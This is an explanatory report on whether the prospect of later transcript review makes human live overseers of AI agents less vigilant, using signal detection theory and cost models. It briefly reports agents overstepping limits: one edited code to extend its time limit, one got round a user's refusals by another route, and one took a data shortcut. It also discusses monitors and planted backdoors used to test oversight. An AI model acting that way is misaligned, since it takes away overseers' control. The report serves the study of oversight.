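# How later review of transcripts affects the vigilance of people who oversee AI agents in real time

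## Live oversight and later review of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or using websites. A wrong action can delete data or expose a password, so a person often watches the agent at work. This person, the live overseer, can stop the agent or refuse an action before it takes effect. The software usually also stores a transcript of the agent's messages, reasoning, actions and results. In later review, a person or another AI system examines that transcript after the agent has acted. This report is about whether live overseers work differently when they know that later review may follow.

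Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to remove an unused feature from a company's web shop. The agent edits some files, runs the tests, and then requests permission to run a command that deletes a directory of old data. The developer knows that the company keeps the whole transcript and that a colleague may read it next week. Knowing this might make her check the command less closely or more closely, or it might make no difference.

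Her situation is now common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did.

### What an agent does and what its transcript holds

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based partly on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, describe an agent as a language model joined to an action layer. The model interprets the user's goal and turns it into a plan, which the action layer executes with tools, memory and outside services. The user hands over some judgment along with the labour, and the result can drift from the goal at either step. For example, when experiments run by Sakana AI's research agent, the AI Scientist, overran a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster.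 Similarly, the developer in the web shop never mentioned a directory of old data, but the agent treated deleting it as part of the job.

Her colleague might, for example, review a transcript from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's documentation page *Session Management* lists the transcript's contents as the user's messages, the agent's responses, each use of a tool with its result, and checkpoints, which are saved states of the session. Entries have timestamps, so her colleague could roughly estimate how long the developer took to approve a command, but couldn't tell whether she read it. According to Anthropic's *claude directory*, the transcript file stores anything that passes through a tool as plain text, including file contents and command output. Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days by default, so a colleague who looks in two months probably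 won't find the transcript unless the company has changed the setting or kept a copy.

Transcripts are long. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The raw log ran to 7,230 words. An agent's explanations of its reasoning are also an unreliable guide to why it acted, so a reviewer who skips to them may be misled.

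Reading a transcript can reveal problems that don't show in the finished work. In the biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, and its figures happened to fall within the accepted range. The team found the shortcut only by going back over the steps. For the developer, the more important risk is that an agent can read a file full of passwords and leave no sign of it in the code it delivers.

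### What a live overseer can and cannot do

Unlike a later reader, a live overseer can prevent an action. She can also pause the agent, redirect it or shut it down. Her decisions depend on understanding what she is looking at, but the permission request often gives her little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that the user's role in approving actions contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports the request was uninformative because it showed the command but not what the command would do to the files. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains. In 80 reports the user had switched the requests off.

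People who click "approve" very often can also stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue." The company's users approve 97% of requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, its August 2026 announcement that automatic checking would replace most of these requests. That rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless and an attentive overseer would also approve nearly all of them.

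Overseers' own reports are better evidence of cursory checking. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully read most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to say this as the rest (61% against 67%, a difference well within chance). Because the figures are self-reported, they probably understate the habit, if anything.

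Live overseers can't always tell whether an agent is respecting their refusals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the limits the refusals had set. Someone reviewing the transcript later would have time to work that out and would also know the outcome.

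### Four ways in which later reviews differ

Later reviews of transcripts can differ in four ways that seem likely to matter to the overseer: whether reviewers can repair the outcome, whether they score her performance, how many transcripts they review, and how long they take.

A correcting review can undo or repair what the live overseer let through, but how much it can repair depends on the action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions by whether they allow exact restoration, allow only compensation, are difficult to recover from, or have irreversible effects. Exact restoration requires more than an undo command. Somebody must also have the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a recovery path that is known to work, and a way to protect whatever people have done since. The colleague can probably restore the deleted directory if the web shop keeps backups, but nobody can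 unsend an email that the agent has sent to the customers.

People already seem to care whether an agent's action can be undone. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose agent and rated how much they wanted to approve each task in advance. They wanted to approve an email, which the agent sent without asking, much more than a higher-stakes task in which the agent picked out a file they could check themselves. The sample is small. The email was also both irreversible and visible to another person, so the ratings can't separate the effects of the two.

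A scoring review judges the overseer's performance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking how long overseers spend on each decision, re-examining their past decisions, or planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseers catch. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, that an employer can reuse the data in performance evaluations, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without overseeing any better. Scoring and repair are independent. The colleague could restore the directory without asking who approved its deletion, and an auditor could mark the developer down for a deletion that can no longer be reversed.

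The share of transcripts reviewed matters much more for catching misses, meaning harmful or faulty actions that the overseer lets through, than for scoring the overseer. Suppose a developer oversees an AI agent, and a colleague later reads a random tenth of her transcripts and spots the problem in four out of five of those that contain a miss. The review then catches 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of her misses, which makes it almost worthless as a safety net. It may still work quite well as a way of scoring her, because a random tenth of her sessions can give a fair picture of her habits over time and she can't tell in advance which sessions will be read.

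Delay makes a review less useful mainly for repairing damage. Restoring the deleted directory is trivial within minutes, but after a week other people's work may depend on the directory being gone, and the backup may have expired. A late score also has less effect on the developer, who has by then forgotten the decision and made hundreds more, but it still has some. A company that reads a sample of transcripts every week may therefore be mostly scoring decisions, even if it set up the review to catch and undo mistakes.

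### How an overseer might respond

Correcting review reduces the harm from a miss. If the colleague will restore the directory anyway, the half-minute the developer spends reading the command prevents less harm, while stopping the agent takes her as much time as before. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which discusses systems for reversing agents' actions, warns that easy rollback could weaken users' incentives to monitor their agents. It suggests that users might pay part of the cost of each rollback. This argument about incentives is not backed by measurements.

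With scoring review, the same miss has worse consequences for the developer personally, even where the company loses nothing. That should make her more careful, and there is some general support for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, appears to vary with accountability as well as with the task and the interface. But much depends on what the reviewer counts. If only misses count against her, her safest course is to refuse anything odd, so she will make more needless stops (blocking acceptable actions). If her manager also counts how much work she finishes, she has a reason to keep approving.

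Real reviews will often do both jobs, since the colleague who restores the directory can see from the transcript that she approved the deletion. Which way the combination pushes her is an empirical matter. There are three ways in which the prospect of review could weaken her oversight:

- She pays less attention, reads the commands less closely, and becomes worse at telling dangerous ones from harmless ones.
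- She reads as closely as ever but changes her threshold, so that a command has to look more suspicious before she stops it.
- She defers: she notices that the deletion is doubtful, approves it, and leaves the decision to next week's reader.

The fourth possibility is that she becomes more careful because she expects to answer for what she approves. The first three are hard to tell apart because in each she approves the deletion and the transcript looks much the same. To distinguish them, researchers need to measure her sensitivity (how well she tells faulty actions from acceptable ones) and her threshold separately, and find out what she left for the reviewer on purpose.

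### Direct evidence and evidence by analogy

Direct evidence would come from an experiment in which some overseers of an AI agent expect later review of the transcript, others don't, and everything else stays the same. Several searches of the preprint server arXiv, up to early December 2026, found no such experiment. The searches did not cover medical databases or the wider web, so one may exist elsewhere.

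The closest evidence comes from a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three tasks. In each round, one of the agent's solutions contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. Between rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). One participant, surprised to have failed a task that had seemed fine, suspected traps and checked more thoroughly from then on.

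Being scored may not have caused this improvement. Every participant saw the results, so there was no comparison group, and an extra round of practice could explain the gain. The participants also judged finished code instead of approving single actions. About nine in ten attempts included some extra checking in both rounds, but people recognised the fault more often in the second, so counting an overseer's checks would not have revealed the improvement.

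Other experiments give people the developer's role but vary something else. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny 12 actions each, and varied the information on the screen. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action as it came up blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group could set rules in advance, and in 114 of their 140 rules they chose to have the agent ask them later. When it did ask, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group without rules. This may reflect deferral, with people postponing a decision and then approving the action when asked. However, they were deferring to their own live decision,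 not to a later review, and which participants saw these requests depended on the rules they had chosen.

Two further experiments vary the promise of review, but the promise is made to the AI agent, so neither is evidence about how a human overseer would react. In one condition of *Interactive Monitoring* (2026), the agent is told that its completed work may be reviewed. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents posted about their own tasks twice as often after learning that a human auditor reviewed their shared chat.

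Interviews and surveys show that many people rely on checking an agent's work afterwards. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, who rarely monitored their agents live and talked most about reviewing the output once the agent had finished. This is consistent with deferral, but the researchers suspect the developers seldom monitored live because they handed over small tasks that the agent finished quickly. The developers also did both the monitoring and the reviewing themselves, so they weren't passing decisions to a colleague. Formal review of agents' actions may still be uncommon. Only 20% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed reported logging or auditing what their agents do. More people may want such records than keep them. When Salerno and colleagues asked a different group of practitioners what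 visibility and control they would like, 57.9% chose lasting records or audit logs.

The rest of the evidence is by analogy, from laboratory studies of people who know that someone else will check the same work, from sports officials before and after video review was introduced, from operators of automated systems that seldom fail, and from people who expect someone to score their decisions. Each analogy applies only to the extent that its later check resembles the one the developer faces. A tennis official whose call goes to ball-tracking review learns the answer almost at once, and the review can usually correct the call. The developer may wait a week for a reviewer who reads one transcript in ten and finds that the deleted directory can't be recovered.

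## Telling less attention, a changed threshold and deferral apart

Suppose the developer approves more dangerous commands after her company introduces later review. We can't tell why from the number of misses alone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick signals out of noise, distinguishes between two possible reasons, a loss of sensitivity and a change of threshold. Detecting deferral requires another measurement.

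### Sensitivity and threshold

According to the theory, the overseer places each action on a single scale of how suspicious it looks. Faulty actions look more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, since a harmless clean-up script can look alarming and a destructive command can look routine. The overseer picks a threshold and stops any action that looks more suspicious than that. Because of the overlap, she will make mistakes wherever she sets it. Lowering the threshold leads to fewer misses but more needless stops, and raising it does the opposite.

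Two rates describe her decisions. The hit rate H is the share of faulty actions that she stops, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of acceptable actions that she stops. The standard version of the theory assumes that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. A function called z turns a proportion into a position on such a curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The two measures are then:

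- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The measure d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves for faulty and acceptable actions. When d′ is 0, the overseer can't tell the two kinds of action apart. The measure c is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between the curves, and a higher c means that an action must look worse before she stops it.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed this framework for people who check the output of AI systems. They point out that someone must choose a standard of fairness before checking for unfairness. Overseers of agents have a similar problem, because whether deleting the directory was a fault depends on what the developer wanted.

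A low d′ can reflect poor information rather than inattention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, distinguishes whether overseers have the right information from whether they notice it. An uninformative permission request can therefore lower the d′ of even an attentive developer.

### One fall in catches, several causes

Suppose an overseer sees 1,000 actions, of which 50 are faulty. She catches 70% of the faults and stops 10% of the acceptable actions, which gives a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.38. Then her company introduces later review, and her catch rate falls to 50%. The table shows three changes that could each have caused this drop.

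| What changed | Faults caught (of 50) | Needless stops (of 950) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 35 (70%) | 95 (10%) | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Only her threshold rose | 25 (50%) | 34 (3.5%) | 1.81 | 0.90 |
| Only her sensitivity fell | 25 (50%) | 213 (22%) | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| She approves two in seven actions unread | 25 (50%) | 68 (7%) | 1.47 | 0.73 |

Her misses are the same whether only her threshold rose or only her sensitivity fell, but her needless stops differ. A higher threshold makes her more reluctant to stop anything, so her needless stops fall along with her catches. With lower sensitivity, she confuses the two kinds of action more often, and her needless stops more than double.

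The 22% rate of needless stops holds only if "only her sensitivity fell" means that c stays at 0.38, so that her threshold stays the same distance from the midpoint between the two curves. If instead acceptable actions look the same as before and only the faulty ones have become harder to spot, her needless stops stay at 10%, and the formulas give a lower d′ and a higher c.

Approving without reading matters more in practice, since it is probably the most natural way for an overseer to pay less attention. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research on people watching for rare signals, explains that someone who stops looking for part of a watch makes fewer catches and fewer false alarms. That pattern is hard to distinguish from a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity. Measured changes in both threshold and sensitivity therefore don't show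 that two separate things happened to the overseer.

The remedy depends on the cause. An overseer whose sensitivity has fallen may need fewer requests, or requests that show what a command will do to the files. Telling her to be stricter would mostly lead her to stop more safe commands. If her threshold has risen, she can already tell harmful commands from safe ones, and her company should review what it has told her about how serious each kind of mistake is.

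A higher threshold may even be sensible. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the standard formula for the best threshold. Adapted to an overseer, the rule is to stop an action when its appearance is at least β* times as likely for a faulty action as for an acceptable one, where

β* = (share acceptable ÷ share faulty) × (stakes of a needless stop ÷ stakes of a miss).

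The stakes of each mistake are the harm it does plus the value of the correct decision in its place. With 5% of actions faulty, the first ratio is 19. The overseer's original threshold is then best if a miss matters about ten times as much as a needless stop, and her new threshold is best if it matters about four times as much. A colleague who can reliably restore deleted directories might lower the stakes of a miss that far, but a review that catches 8% of misses could not.

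In experiments on AI-assisted decisions, people's thresholds have shifted while their sensitivity stayed about the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. In all three versions with a recommendation, people needed less evidence to say a theme was present than people without AI help did (c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower), but overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but no different thresholds.

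Accuracy can also change when only the threshold has moved. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to check restaurant recommendations, and varied how detailed an account of the work came with each one. With more detail, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The models still caught nearly every error, but they wrongly rejected 60% of the correct recommendations, up from 39%. Their d′ stayed roughly level, so they had become more suspicious without becoming worse at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Both experiments show that the method can detect a change of threshold, but neither varied the promise of later review, so they don't show whether review would cause such a change in people who oversee agents.

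### Deferral as a third response

An overseer who doubts an action can stop it, allow it, or let it through for the reviewer to judge later. If the software offers only "approve" and "deny", it logs every deferred action as approved, which makes deferrals indistinguishable from other approvals.

In the worked example, suppose the overseer reads as carefully as before and finds the same 130 actions suspicious, but stops only the 59 worst and leaves the other 71, ten of them faulty, to next week's reader. The log will have 25 catches and 34 needless stops, exactly as if she had raised her threshold. If she instead defers two in seven of her would-be stops regardless of how bad they look, perhaps whenever she is in a hurry, the log will match that of an overseer who approves two in seven actions unread. So H and F alone can't identify deferral, and researchers could mistake it for a raised threshold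 or for less attention, depending on how she defers.

The difference matters because an overseer who defers knows which actions she doubts. If she can flag the 71 doubtful actions, the reviewer has a short list with ten faults in it. Without flags, he has to search 941 approved actions with 25 faults among them. A reviewer who catches only 8% of misses will find, on average, fewer than one of the ten faults she left for him.

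The simplest way to measure deferral is to let overseers mark an action as doubtful when they approve it. Researchers can then calculate H and F twice, first counting the marked actions as allowed and then counting them as noticed. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) describes a similar standard method, in which people rate their confidence and each step on the rating scale serves as a separate threshold. In the example where the overseer stops only the worst actions, the hit rate is 50% when marked actions count as allowed and 70% when they count as noticed, and d′ is 1.81 both times. An overseer who had stopped reading would have few doubts to mark, so her hit rate would stay low in both calculations.

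The mark doesn't prove that the overseer was relying on the reviewer, since she may have noticed a risk and decided to accept it. An experiment should therefore also give the marking button to overseers who expect no review, and ask people in both groups why they used it. Having the button might also lead overseers to defer when they otherwise wouldn't.

Referring a doubtful case to someone else isn't always a failure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts refusing an action that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, and recommends raising the matter with whoever has the authority to decide. The developer could do that by asking her colleague before the deletion runs, but if she leaves it for him to find in the transcript, the deletion will already have happened.

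### Why approval rates, confidence and time are not enough

Approval rates are a poor measure of vigilance, although companies already have them. At the start of the worked example, the overseer approves 87% of actions. Someone who stopped 130 actions at random would have the same approval rate but would catch only six or seven of the 50 faults. Overall accuracy is no better as a measure, because acceptable actions are so common. When the overseer's threshold for stopping an action goes up, the share of her decisions that are correct rises from 89% to 94%, even though she misses ten more faults.

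Confidence is a poor substitute too, since people who miss an agent's hidden faults are often confident that the work is fine.

Time spent is more informative, but a longer time can have several causes. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Part of the extra time may have gone into repairing the fault after finding it. Sterchi and colleagues found that airport screeners took about 11 seconds over harmless bags, up from 7, when told to pass a bag only if they recognised every object as harmless. The screeners caught more weapons but also rejected more harmless bags, and the study's better measures of detection showed no significant gain, so the extra time accompanied a changed threshold. An overseer may also take longer over a permission request because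 she is away from her desk.

### Seeded faults

To calculate a hit rate, researchers need to know the total number of faulty actions, including those that nobody noticed. Ordinary records don't contain this number. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track defects in AI-produced work and record when each was found. That is useful, but defects in scientific papers, for instance, may be found only long after publication.

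Counting discovered faults is especially misleading in a study of later review, because the reviewers discover faults too. If a company reads the transcripts of one group of developers and not of another, it will find more missed faults in the first group even if both groups oversee their agents equally well.

Seeded faults, which are errors that the researchers plant, avoid this problem. The researchers must make sure that a planted error does no damage if the overseer approves it. They also need actions that they know are acceptable in order to calculate F.

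Other industries already test their staff on cases with known answers. Many airports project stored images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, and laboratory staff test samples whose results only the regulator knows. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite both as precedents for testing the oversight of AI companies' own agents. They propose placing flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, among the agents' actions and reporting the share that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers catch. According to their report, researchers have run such tests on the AI monitors, but nobody has published one of the people who review what the monitors flag. They warn that the results would probably overstate real detection, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

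Airport experience suggests that good fakes are hard to make. Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fake weapons projected into X-ray images of baggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The ratings implied that 34% of the images contained a visible artefact or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with bags. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. A fake deletion planted to test someone overseeing an AI agent would have the same weakness if it had nothing to do with the agent's task.

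Seeding can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to make people better at finding rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold would. And if overseers know that someone is counting how many seeded faults they catch, they are already under a scoring review. An experiment on the promise of review should therefore seed both groups at the same rate, tell both the same thing about it, and withhold the results until the end.

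Seeded faults measure how well people detect problems, but not how many real problems there are. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) makes this point about testers who try to carry weapons into stadiums, and suggests also re-screening a random sample of visitors who have already passed. The equivalent for agents is a careful second look at a random sample of approved actions.

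### How many seeded faults an experiment needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in the hit rate from 70% to 55%. They want an 80% chance of finding it if it is real (80% power), and use the usual 5% significance level. If every decision is independent, the number of seeded faults needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.70 − 0.55)² ≈ 160.

Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each overseer sees ten faults and her answers correlate at 0.1, the researchers must multiply the number of faults they need by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 304 faults, or 31 overseers. Giving each person 20 faults reduces this only to 24 overseers, so recruiting more people helps more than lengthening the test.

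An experiment of this size is feasible. If 5% of actions are faulty, each overseer makes 200 decisions, and 190 of them are on acceptable actions, which is enough to estimate her rate of needless stops well. Starting from the figures in the worked example, a change of threshold alone would cut needless stops from 10% to about 5%, while a loss of sensitivity alone would raise them to about 19%. Smaller effects need much larger samples. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% in the share of faults caught would take nearly 1,400 independent faults per group, or about 260 overseers with ten faults each.

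### Where the model fits badly

When faults are rare, an overseer may see only three and catch them all. The hit rate is then 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a catch and one fault, giving 3.5 out of 4, but an estimate from three faults is still very rough.

Needless stops can also be too rare to tell these explanations apart. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that when false alarms start near zero they have no room to fall, so a higher threshold becomes indistinguishable from lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate repeat older advice to design tasks with a false-alarm rate above 2%. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests, so their false-alarm rate can't be far above 2% and may well be below it. An overseer who needlessly stops 1% of acceptable actions would stop about two in 190, and a drop from two to none could easily be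 chance.

The rarity of faults also affects the overseer directly. In a simulated baggage-screening task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, reducing the share of bags with a weapon from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, treat this effect as a change of threshold. A hit rate measured when 5% of actions are seeded faults therefore probably overstates the share of faults an overseer would catch from an agent that goes wrong once in a thousand actions.

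Another weak point is the assumption that both bell curves have the same width. Sterchi and colleagues tested it with the screeners who had been told to be stricter. Among the 21 who followed the instruction, d′ for familiar weapons fell from 2.25 to 2.01. The fall was probably an artefact of the formula, because eye tracking showed that they looked at the weapons about as often as before, and a measure that allows for unequal widths barely changed (2.03 and 2.08). The widths likely differ because some weapons are much harder to see than others, which widens the curve for bags that contain one. Agents' faults surely vary in how hard they are to spot too. If the widths in the worked example differed as much as Sterchi and colleagues assumed, a change of threshold alone would take needless stops to 1.6% instead of 3.5%. Researchers who plan to report d′ should therefore collect ratings, which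 let them estimate the widths.

The theory fits worst when a fault unfolds over many steps. An agent might read a file of passwords, copy part of it into a log, and later send the log to an outside service. Each step can look acceptable, and the theory offers no natural way to decide which one is the fault. It is better to score the whole sequence, count a catch only if the overseer steps in before the harm occurs, and record how early she does so. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance, so a hit rate on seeded faults covers only the kinds that somebody thought to seed.

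An overseer may also need several steps to catch a fault. Dissanayake and colleagues traced 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden fault. In 40 of them the participant checked something relevant to the task, and in 35 the check produced evidence of the fault. Participants recognised the evidence in 30 of those attempts and repaired the fault in 26. In two more attempts, they repaired it by other routes. In the five attempts where they didn't recognise the evidence, it was on the screen and they misread it. A single hit rate does not distinguish those five from the attempts in which nobody looked. The distinction matters here because the promise of later review might affect how hard people look without changing how well they understand what they find.

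## The argument that a safety net makes overseers relax

If a colleague will restore the deleted directory next week, the developer has less reason to read the deletion command closely today. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Later review repairs some of the harm from misses.
2. Live attention is therefore worth less, because the reviewer would have repaired some of the harm that it prevents.
3. Overseers pay attention according to what it is worth.
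4. So overseers who expect later review pay less attention.

Even a conscientious developer with 200 requests to get through would follow this reasoning if she wanted to spend her time where it does the most good. But how much she should relax depends on how much damage the later review repairs, and on how else the review affects her.

### When to stop an action

Suppose the developer thinks that a command has a probability p of being faulty. Let Cs be the cost of a needless stop and Cm the cost of a miss. If she stops the command, her expected loss is (1 − p) × Cs, and if she approves it, her expected loss is p × Cm. Stopping is the better choice when

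p > Cs ÷ (Cs + Cm).

Doctors use a version of this rule when a diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the decision is whether to stop an agent, B becomes Cm and H becomes Cs. The β* formula for the best threshold leads to the same decisions, but it starts from how a command looks rather than the probability that it is faulty.

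If a needless stop wastes 2 minutes of work and a miss wastes 100, the cut-off is 2 ÷ 102, or 2.0%. If later review repairs 60% of the harm, a miss wastes only 40 minutes and the cut-off rises to 2 ÷ 42, or 4.8%. The developer should now approve a command with a 3% chance of being faulty, which she would have stopped before.

A weak review changes the cut-off very little. The colleague who reads one transcript in ten and catches 8% of misses would move it only to 2.1%, even if he could repair everything he found.

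### When close reading is worth the time

The developer could raise her threshold from 2.0% to 4.8% and still read as carefully as before. Whether careful reading is still worth her time is a separate calculation. Suppose that 5% of commands are faulty, that she would approve all the faulty ones if she only glanced at them, and that close reading would let her catch 40% of them. Without later review, close reading saves 0.05 × 0.40 × 100 minutes = 2.0 minutes per command, so she should do it if it takes 1 minute. If a later review repairs 60% of the harm, close reading saves only 0.05 × 0.40 × 40 minutes = 0.8 minutes, so she should stop. In this example, close reading is no longer worthwhile once the review repairs more than half of the harm.

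On these numbers, the overseer is right to relax when there is a later review. If she reads closely and there is no review, the reading takes a minute per command and the faults she still misses do 3.0 minutes of harm. With the review and no close reading, the harm is 2.0 minutes. Close reading would reduce that to 1.2 minutes, but it would take a minute to save 0.8. These figures don't include the reviewer's time.

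Overseers can also relax by degrees. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a model from search theory in which the chance of still not having found a fault falls exponentially as the checker keeps looking. The best time to spend checking is

k × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = k ÷ (c − r).

Here q is the share of work that is faulty, k is the average time needed to find a fault in faulty work, r is the time needed to fix it, and c is the time lost by letting it through. If q is below q†, checking isn't worth starting. With Lijo's example values (k = 5 minutes, r = 10 minutes, c = 600 minutes) and 5% of drafts faulty, the checker should spend 8.9 minutes on each draft, and 0.85% of drafts will go out with a fault.

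Adding a later review that repairs 60% of the harm cuts c to 240. The best checking time then falls to 4.2 minutes, and the share of drafts that go out with a fault rises to 2.2%. The harm left after the review is 5.2 minutes per draft, almost the same as the 5.1 without it, so nearly all the benefit of the review is time saved on checking. This happens only if the overseer was checking drafts before the review was added. If she was already approving everything unread, she could not check any less, and the review would cut the harm by the full 60%.

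The share of faulty actions matters as much as the review. If 1% of commands are faulty instead of 5%, close reading saves only 0.4 minutes per command even without later review, which is less time than it takes. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a related result by Bastani and Cachon, that under certain payment schemes the cost of keeping people's effort up can grow rapidly as the AI system becomes more accurate. So a developer might stop reading because her agent has improved. If her company introduced later review in the same month, a before-and-after comparison would make it look as if the review had caused her to stop.

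### Harm that nobody can repair

The first premise fails wherever the harm is irreversible, and tools for recording what agents do seem to be much more common than tools for undoing it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public sources about agents, including research papers and technical documents. They found clear accounts of monitoring records in 37 and of recovery in only 2. These counts probably understate what exists, because developers may have recovery systems they don't describe publicly. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that systems for undoing outside effects such as payments are rarer still.

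*Can You Undo It?* gives a rough idea of how many agent actions can't be undone. Of 203 tools in its registry that let agents change something, it labels 115 as irreversible. The labels are drafts. When one of the paper's two authors re-rated a sample of 148 with AI help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as less reversible and 6 as more reversible. The registry also counts each tool once, however often agents use it, and a coding agent probably edits files far more often than it sends emails.

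A transcript doesn't make an action reversible, because at best it records the earlier state, and restoring that state takes more than a record. Restoring it can also do damage. *Can You Undo It?* reports tests in which restoring a saved copy of a whole text file erased edits that someone else had made since.

This objection limits the argument to reversible actions. The developer has reason to relax over a directory that her colleague can restore, but not over an email to customers, for which the cut-off is still 2.0% and close reading still saves 2.0 minutes. If overseers really are weighing up what their attention is worth, they should relax only over the reversible actions. An experiment could test this by mixing reversible and irreversible actions. If overseers became equally careless about both, they would be responding to the mere existence of a review, which would be more dangerous.

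### Faults that overseer and reviewer both miss

The figure of 0.8 minutes assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch the faults the developer would catch and the ones she would miss. This may not be true of real reviewers. Suppose the developer would catch 40 of 100 faults by reading closely, and the reviewer would later catch and repair 60 of the same 100.

- If their catches are independent, he would catch 24 of her 40. Her reading saves the other 16, and is worth 0.8 minutes per command.
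- If he would catch all of her 40 and 20 others, her reading saves nothing.
- If he would catch exactly the 60 that she misses, her reading is worth the full 2.0 minutes, and together they catch everything.

Shared blind spots are usually, and rightly, seen as a reason not to rely on the review. In the second case, the developer and her colleague together catch only 60 faults in 100 however hard she works, compared with 76 if their catches were independent. But she also has the most reason to relax in this case, because her colleague will find whatever she would have found. Shared blind spots therefore weaken the first premise but strengthen the second. Companies that want live overseers to stay alert should choose reviewers who look for different things than the overseers do, and should tell the overseers what those things are.

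Later reviewers may share blind spots with the overseer or the agent. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed faults because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular fault. A colleague who runs the same generic tests a week later will see them pass again. An AI reviewer may share the agent's blind spots if both run on the same model. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also explain and validate its own work, and only 4 of their 63 sources clearly described an independent validator.

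### Whether overseers respond to what attention is worth

Some laboratory studies test the whole argument by telling people that someone else will check the same work. Other experiments test only the third premise and suggest that people respond to incentives in the right direction but not very precisely.

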